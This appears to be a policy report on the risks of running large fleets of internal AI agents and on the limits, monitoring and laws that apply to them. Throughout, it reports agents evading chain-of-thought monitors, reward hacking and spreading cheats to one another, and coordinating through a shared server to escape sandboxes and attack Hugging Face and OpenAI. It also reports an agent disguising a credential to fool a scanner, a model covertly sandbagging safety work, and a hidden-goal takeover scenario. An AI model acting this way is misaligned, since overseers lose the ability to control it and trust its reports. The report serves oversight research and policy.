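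Monitors are more likely to catch misbehavior if they can read an agent's reasons for acting. Models like Astra write out some of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. But OpenAI found that under adversarial conditions, Astra-class models could evade monitors that read this reasoning, largely in tests that instructed the model to try. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

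Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. The newsletter quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now". Shorter written reasoning would leave monitors fewer tokens to read, but it would remove some of the most useful ones.

### Whether reviewers can keep up with workers

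Oversight can keep up as the number of agents grows, because the chips that run agents can also run automated monitors. A developer that doubles both its agents and its monitors still uses the same share of its computing power for monitoring.

A developer would have enough hardware for automated monitors to review all of its agents' work. Even if each reviewer used as much computing power as the agent it checked, the developer would only have to halve the number of working agents. A tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could run 630,000 frontier-model agents without reviewers, or 315,000 with a full-time reviewer each. A company that declined to do this would be choosing speed over safety.

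The number of human reviewers is harder to scale. With the same monitor, ten times as many sessions produce ten times as many alerts. To keep the number of alerts constant, the developer has to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten, and if it only raises the alert threshold, the monitor will miss more. The review workload looks manageable for now. Agent hours per researcher at OpenAI nearly doubled between mid-August and October. If alerts grew at that pace from 50 a week, there would be about 300 a week after six months, and 13 people could read them in full.

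However, people have already fallen behind in a related area of Anthropic's work. The company uses automated review to check its reinforcement learning environments for tasks that a model could cheat on, and a person had to rule on each environment the system flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them.

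Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers of agent sessions could easily make the same mistake. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer will expect the next flag to be false too, and in the worked example that guess is right 99% of the time.

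Adding reviewers also does not improve their judgement. The models that Epoch AI tested preferred their own output to better human work, and a reviewer that is a copy of the worker may share its blind spots. A different model may have different blind spots, but an older one may not understand what a newer one is doing, and using a competitor's model would mean showing that competitor the developer's most sensitive research.

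AI review scales best where something other than a model's opinion can settle whether the work is good, as a proof checker did for the Navier–Stokes result. AI safety research usually has no such check, and a developer may have to rely on people to judge whether a disappointing result means the idea was bad or the agent didn't really try.

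## Which risks grow with the number of copies

A developer whose agents complete a million sessions a day should expect a one-in-a-million failure about once a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low, it would first have to run about three million tests without a failure. Running many copies also creates problems that a lone copy doesn't have, because copies share the same faults and can imitate one another's bad behaviour. Other risks depend more on how fast the copies work, what they can access and who controls them than on how many there are.

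### Rare failures

In the simplest case, failures grow in proportion to use:

**expected failures = failure rate per session × number of sessions**

At the AgentX pace of one request every 36 seconds, an average coding session of the kind Wu and colleagues recorded would take about an hour and a half. At that rate, 65,000 agents running nonstop would complete a million sessions a day. A tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could run at least three times that many agents. Faster agents finish more sessions, so extra speed raises the number of failures just as extra copies do.

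Ten times as many agents make ten times as many mistakes, but they also do ten times as much work, so the increase isn't alarming in itself when people can undo the mistakes. The total matters most for failures that would be unacceptable even once, such as an agent leaking the model's weights.

Tests can't easily rule out failures this rare. If a model fails in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* tests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that

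**failure rate < 3 ÷ *n***

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day in 100,000 sessions | Failures a day in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | up to 300 | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 30 | up to 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | up to 3 | up to 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | up to 0.1 | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Writing three million realistic and varied tests and grading them reliably would be much harder than finding the computing power to run them, since 65,000 agents could get through them in three days.

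A passed test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, therefore measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query. If the unwanted behaviour is one specific answer, the tester can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Many queries that look safe after one try turn out to have a small chance of producing the behaviour.

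The next step is to measure how this chance rises among the most dangerous queries. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour 0.005% of the time and the worst in 1,000 elicits it 0.7% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −10 and −5. Jones and colleagues found that the size of this logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it halves, which gives −2.5 for the worst query in 10,000, or a probability of 8%, and −1.25 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore run all 1,000 test queries without seeing a failure and still predict that one of the first 100,000 real queries would have a 29% chance of eliciting the behaviour.

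The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest-risk queries in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The lower rate is useful because underestimates give false reassurance. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

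Applying the method to internal agents would take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues studied single answers, while an agent's session has many rounds and can go wrong in any of them. Rerunning 10,000 sessions 100 times each would take a million sessions, a day's work for 65,000 agents. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated at most a thousandfold and assumed that test queries resemble real ones.

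### Why test rates don't carry over to internal work

Failure rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these rates held across a million sessions a day, between 8,000 and 628,000 of those sessions would involve cheating, depending on the model.

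There are good reasons to think these rates wouldn't hold outside the test. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan averages the rates over the scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If a developer's agents often faced situations like that scenario, they would cheat far more than 0.8% of the time, and if they never did, they might not cheat at all.

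The rate of cheating also depends on what testers count and what they tell the agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions didn't forbid it. Strict instructions cut one measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more.

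More capable models won't necessarily cheat less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability tests. The news site CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between how capable a model was and how much it cheated. Models also failed to acknowledge their cheating, so a developer can't count on agents to report it.

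Finally, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how an agent inside the company may differ from the system outsiders test in its configuration, access and stakes. The same mistake can do much more damage if the agent can change the code that trains the next model. A developer can reduce this risk without running fewer agents by limiting which ones can change that code. If only one agent in a hundred has access, only about one mistake in a hundred can affect the code directly.

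### The same mistake in every session

Copies of one model can fail together, which the average number of failures doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents make one each day, and the number almost always stays between 2 and 20. If one shared condition triggers the mistake in all of them, all 1,000 make it on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but a team that can clean up ten mistakes a day may be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

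The trigger might be a misleading document that every agent reads, or an overnight update that replaces the model in every session. Real copies fall between the two extremes because their contexts differ and their outputs are partly random.

Correlated errors also limit how much a developer gains by asking many copies the same question and averaging their answers. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two copies' errors, then for *n* copies

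**equivalent number of independent copies = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)**

With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million.

Identical weights also help safety because tests of one copy are informative about all of them, whereas a company has to judge each employee's reliability separately. Shared test results and the ability to fix every copy at once both help most with faults that show up often. A fault with a rare trigger can escape the tests and then appear in all the copies on the same day.

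#### Using another model as a reviewer

Different models often make the same mistakes, so having a different model check the work may not avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies.

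Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so errors in the key would account for a larger share of their apparent ones. Still, errors in the key are unlikely to explain agreement this widespread.

Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the others without an answer key. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. It underrated models more accurate than itself, which is a problem for a developer that uses an older, more trusted model to check a newer one.

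These graders weren't copies of the models they graded. A reviewer built on the worker's own model would probably share more of its errors, although it might catch some by looking at the work afresh. Suppose 100,000 agents each make one code change an hour, or 2.4 million a day in total, and 1% of the changes contain a serious mistake. If a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the worker's misses a tenth of these mistakes, 2,400 get through each day. If a reviewer shares enough of the worker's errors to miss half of them, 12,000 get through. Adding more copies of the same reviewer would help very little.

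*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger correlations in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. But this measure exaggerates the models' shared blind spots. If an event with a true probability of 10% happens, every good forecaster will be wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

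### Bad behaviour that spreads

Agents that can see one another's work can pick up one another's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

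When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though the increase varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, because they could see in the rejected code a method that would pass the test.

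Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

This means an agent's failure rate can depend on how many others it is connected to. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted and, in the worst case, every agent in a group copies any member that cheats. The next table shows what would happen with a million agents.

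| Group size | Share of groups with at least one cheat | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4% | 39,000 |
| 256 | 92% | 920,000 |

Real agents don't copy every cheat, and Vaid's tasks made cheating unusually tempting because honest code couldn't pass. The effect faded quickly. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% without that history. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. A developer could limit the spread by keeping groups small, restarting agents often and removing rejected work from shared records, although agents that share less also learn less from one another's good work.

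### Coordination between copies

The clearest real case of coordination happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company investigating it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (The investigation didn't cover the related breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.)

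The number of agents probably mattered partly because, with tens of thousands looking for a way around their restrictions, only one had to find a channel that the others could use. The group also reached milestones that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. Some agents risked their own chances of success to get information for the others.

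However, many of the agents also shared a reason to cheat, because OpenAI had unintentionally made their tasks impossible. A hundred agents with the same impossible tasks and the same way to communicate might have done something similar on a smaller scale, but nobody has rerun the evaluation with fewer agents.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warned of a more deliberate kind of coordination. They imagine a model that has goals its developer didn't intend and hides them while it works on AI research. Because its results are good, the developer gives it more computing power and more freedom, and it uses its access to influence the next model and weaken the systems that monitor it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies might be working throughout the company and its partners, and removing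 them could be very difficult.

In this scenario, most of the damage comes from the copies' access, and their number makes it harder to reverse. The scenario also assumes that the copies keep the same hidden goal across separate sessions, which identical weights make possible but don't guarantee. In the July incident, the agents were mainly trying to get passing scores, a much narrower goal than control of the company. This is some evidence against the scenario as a description of current models. But the incident also shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without a long-term plan, so a developer can't rule out coordination just by showing that its model has no hidden goal.

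### Damage before anyone responds

How much agents can do before people stop them depends on both their number and their speed:

**actions before a stop = agents × actions per hour × hours until the stop**

In the case Rein described, 2.5 hours passed between human review and shutdown. In that time, 700 agents each acting every 36 seconds would take 175,000 actions, or 525,000 if each worked three times as fast.

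Stix and colleagues warn of an insider threat that works at 100 times human speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast service already generates text at about 90 times the rate of human thought, though an agent using it still has to wait for its tools.

A developer can stop its agents far more easily than a company can stop a thousand rogue employees. The agents run on the developer's chips, so cutting off access to the model stops every session at once. This doesn't undo changes the agents have already made, and it doesn't stop a copy running somewhere else. Shutting the agents down also becomes more disruptive as the company relies on them more. If hundreds of thousands of agents are managing training runs and customer services, the person with the authority to stop them may hesitate to act on an alert that is probably false.

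The same problem can arise more slowly in research. In an example from Stix and colleagues, better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and internal agents cut it to a ninth. A year of progress then takes six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles, since two years at the old pace would also cut the computing power needed to a ninth. The developer has less time to test each model before using it to build the next one, and governments may not know that anything has changed.

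METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, which is close to this example, though the estimate measures progress on benchmarks. A shortage of chips for experiments may limit further acceleration. Agents could also speed up testing and safety research, but this helps only if developers assign enough agents to the work and can trust the results. GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety tasks, which shows why developers might not be able to trust such results.

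### A few people with a very large staff

Large projects usually need the cooperation of many people, which makes abuses of power harder to carry out. If each of 1,000 employees has even a 1% chance of exposing an illegal plan, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. Replacing the employees with copies of one model could remove most of that protection, because if one copy is willing to help, the others probably are too.

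Stix and colleagues argue that an executive and a few trusted researchers could use their access to a company's best model to gain power over rivals or even a government. Since much of the progress could come from software, outsiders might see no unusual chip purchases. Regulators would be too slow to respond, and workers would have less influence over a company that hardly needed them.

The risk grows with the number of agents, but it depends even more on how many people can direct them. By the estimate based on METR's tasks, agents running on a tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could do the work of 120,000 to 1.2 million people, on tasks they can complete. Those tasks don't yet include much of the planning and judgement needed to take over an institution, so there is good reason to doubt that an attempt would succeed soon.

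Other developers' agents are another obstacle. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers had computing power within a factor of three of one another. Using a tenth of a company's chips in secret would also be difficult, because it would take about a fifth of the computing power available for research and other teams would notice. But 1% of OpenAI's chips could still run 21,000 or more frontier agents, and a senior executive could probably explain away the use of that many chips.

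A model that reliably refuses to help with such plans would be a strong safeguard, since every copy would refuse. It would also be a single point of failure, because anyone able to retrain the model, or to use a version without its usual safeguards, could run copies that would all help.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers and testers disclosed several cases in which agents exceeded their permitted limits. OpenAI and AISI both reported new cases on the same day in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent used fake identities to plant malicious software and another broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that models from both companies took unauthorised actions online during the British tests.

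METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted role and engaged in some form of deception. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and made public, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The rate would be about one in 230,000 if they came from ten million sessions, and about one in 23 million if they came from a billion.

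Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million. At a million sessions a day, that rate would mean one incident every four months, assuming that the search missed nothing and that future sessions resemble past ones. Such an average can be misleading when many copies act together, as in OpenAI's July incident, when about 700 agents from a single evaluation joined the same attack within days.

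Detection times have ranged from at most 15 minutes, in the OpenAI case that Rein described, to about seven months, in one of Anthropic's four serious incidents. The longest delays may be missing from this range, because it covers only incidents that have been found.

Scale clearly played a part in the July incident. In most of the other cases, access seems to have mattered more, since even a single agent can do harm if it can reach real outside systems, as Claude could in Anthropic's four incidents. Running more sessions still gave such cases more chances to occur. Outsiders would need to know how many comparable sessions ended without an incident to measure that effect, and developers rarely publish that number.

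## Limits on internal agents, and what developers must report

When OpenAI put its most capable model under tighter security in August 2026, that model's share of the chips used for one kind of research dropped sharply within a week, and other models took over most of the freed chips. A developer has several ways to limit how many copies it runs, but a limit on one model may hardly change the total across all its models. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. California's law and the EU's code of practice both cover some internal use, but neither requires a developer to report how many agents it runs or how much computing power they get.

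### Quotas on chips and sessions

A quota of 10,000 GB300s would limit a frontier model to roughly 10,000 to 50,000 agents, at one to five per chip. The same chips could run 575,000 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a team could run many times more agents within the quota by switching to a model that needs less compute per agent. A quota on sessions limits the number of agents directly, but staff can still get more work out of each session by running it faster. A session quota also has to count subagents, or someone with ten permitted sessions could have a hundred agents running.

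A company could base its quota on the number of alerts that people can review. If its 32 reviewers can handle the alerts from at most 65,000 agents, it would stop at 65,000 until it hired more reviewers or improved the monitor. The company would lose the work that extra agents would have done, and this is the quota's main weakness, because the executives who set it can raise it as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.

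Monitoring also uses part of any quota. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is at least four times the 2 to 5% needed for one model to read everything once. OpenAI's system checks every token with small detectors and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. At 20%, agents running on 210,000 chips would need another 42,000 chips for their monitors.

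A quota can also fail to cover the agents that cause harm. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research systems in July were being tested, so a cap on employees' coding sessions wouldn't have applied to them.

### Expanding access in steps

Gradual access lets a developer find problems while few copies are running. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems found during limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

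OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The company then restored limited access.

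The size of each step matters. After *n* clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage has ten times as many sessions, it should be ready for

**up to 3/*n* × 10*n* = 30 failures**

whatever *n* is. If the next stage only doubles the number of sessions, the limit is six. Small steps are therefore safer, but they take longer, and during that time the company's best model does less work than it could.

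Testing in steps can still miss problems that appear only in large groups, such as one agent finding a channel that all the others can use.

### Narrower permissions

An agent that summarises experiments needs to read the results, but it doesn't need to edit the training code or use the internet. Removing access it doesn't need limits the damage from a mistake without reducing the number of agents. Restricting access takes a good deal of engineering, and it delays work whenever a task turns out to need something the agent can't reach.

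Permissions often fail at the services that many agents share. OpenAI ran its test agents in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, but let them install software through one internal server. That server had limited internet access, and agents used it to leave messages for one another and to get online.

Anthropic has chosen a blunter restriction, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact minimal, according to its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

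The suspension protects outsiders if a test goes wrong, but it makes the tests less realistic. A model that behaves well in an imitation of the web may not behave well on the real one, and its developer would find out only after giving it access. The suspension applies to evaluations, not to the everyday work agents do for Anthropic's staff.

### Records of every running copy

A developer can keep a register that ties each running instance to an approved job and records the person responsible, the model version, the instance's permissions, and the job's end time. Subagents would inherit the job of the agent that launched them. Staff can use such a register to find forgotten sessions and to stop one group of agents without stopping the rest. The register would also make it harder for an executive to run a large private workforce of agents.

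The register is only useful if someone compares it with what the chips are doing. At OpenAI's size, a check that tolerated a 1% mismatch could miss more than 20,000 frontier agents. The register also has to be kept on systems the agents can't change, because an agent with administrator rights could otherwise add itself.

Even a perfect register wouldn't show what agents do within their jobs. The agents that caused the trouble at OpenAI in July were all running in evaluations the company had started itself.

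### The July breach at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on the shared software server asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an agent got onto the internet through the same server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know the agents had a message board.

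By July 4, the agents' heavy use had made the server unusable. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the server. The rebuild happened to erase the messages. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had internet access and a message board again.

From July 13 to July 19, while some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others worked their way into OpenAI's own network. They gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported the company's virtual machines. On July 19, almost ten weeks after the first note, an alert about unusual credential use led staff to the agents. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or products.

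A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. The company was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors partly by studying this incident.

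#### What OpenAI paused

On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Staff then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

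For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The largest planned run was delayed much longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its restart date as August 28. Other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says the new security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a figure.

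The fall in chip allocation came later and had a different cause. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July breach. From then on, Astra had to run in more secure environments, and many workloads weren't ready to move. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

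These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips used for that work fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. The total fell by only about 2%.

The restriction achieved OpenAI's aim of keeping a potentially dangerous model out of environments that weren't secure enough. It did much less to slow research, because researchers found other uses for the chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted its own restriction to succeed. A company that resented a government limit on one model would presumably move its chips to other work at least as quickly. A rule meant to limit the total amount of agent work therefore has to cap that total rather than restrict a single model.

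### Pausing a fleet

A pause is the only one of these limits that can stop harm already under way. It also interrupts useful jobs, and a long training run may lose any progress since its last saved state. If staff can stop agents in smaller groups, a false alarm disrupts less work and staff will hesitate less to order a pause.

After the July breach, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In that time, 10,000 agents that each act every 36 seconds would take 500,000 actions. OpenAI's eventual goal is automatic shutdown for severe cases.

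Automatic shutdown can fail too. On September 20 an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system meant to end the run automatically didn't work. This was the run that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop, five times the 30-minute limit.

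OpenAI paused training again because the upgrades it had made after the July attack had proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On October 23 it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI was much better off learning this from its own tests, but the escapes also suggest that containment will need constant repair as models improve.

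Some American lawmakers want legislation on shutdowns. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentions a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's shutdown system failed in September, so a requirement to have one wouldn't have been enough, though a requirement to test it regularly on running agents might have helped.

### What the laws require

#### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use most explicitly. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer controls internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion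 in damage. The definition includes risks from a developer's own use of a model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The public won't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

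Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July breach qualifies. It caused no injuries, and it began in a test of hacking ability, but the test wasn't meant to make agents attack the company running it.

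#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version adopts some of California's key definitions and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The law can therefore cover models that are not on sale. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Either amount is less than a company the size of OpenAI spends on computing in a day.

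The law also lets a new state office write rules. If a state wanted to ask for figures on internal agents, writing a rule might be quicker than passing another law.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect at the same time. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could add a lot because an auditor can compare a company's claims with its records. But if an auditor's job is to check whether a company follows its own framework, the auditor will have little to check about internal agents when the framework makes few promises about them.

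The main duties in the New York and Illinois laws don't include reporting the number of agents or their computing power.

#### The European Union

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. The Code may therefore not cover a model that stays inside the company, like the one behind the July breach.

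If the code covers a model, the developer must assess serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That would include much of what internal research agents do. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

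The code also suggests that developers run extra tests when a model passes certain trigger points, and one of its examples is the amount of computing power used to run it. This is probably the closest any of these rules comes to addressing the number of copies. But each developer chooses its own trigger points, and the code doesn't call for a count of agents.

### What developers' own frameworks cover

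OpenAI has two frameworks. It uses one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU code. This framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use. For internal use, it covers only the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

OpenAI's broader policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities. Models with "Critical" capabilities also need them during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in the Critical category, so the rule on safeguards during development didn't apply to the model that drove the July breach.

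This is a serious gap, because a model doesn't need critical abilities to do damage if hundreds of copies cooperate. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

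Anthropic assesses its internal use in periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed one of them. Outside review is an advantage over a framework that only the company interprets. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as updated in September 2025, extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. This requirement is unusual because it depends on the extent of use as well as the model's abilities. It would be much easier to check if "large-scale" were defined by a fixed number.

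### Whether developers should report how many agents they run

OpenAI already publishes some figures voluntarily, and it argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. But voluntary reporting lets a company choose what to leave out. OpenAI reports agent hours per researcher but not how many researchers it has. Every estimate of how many agents it is running therefore depends on a guess at that number, which OpenAI could replace by publishing the actual figure.

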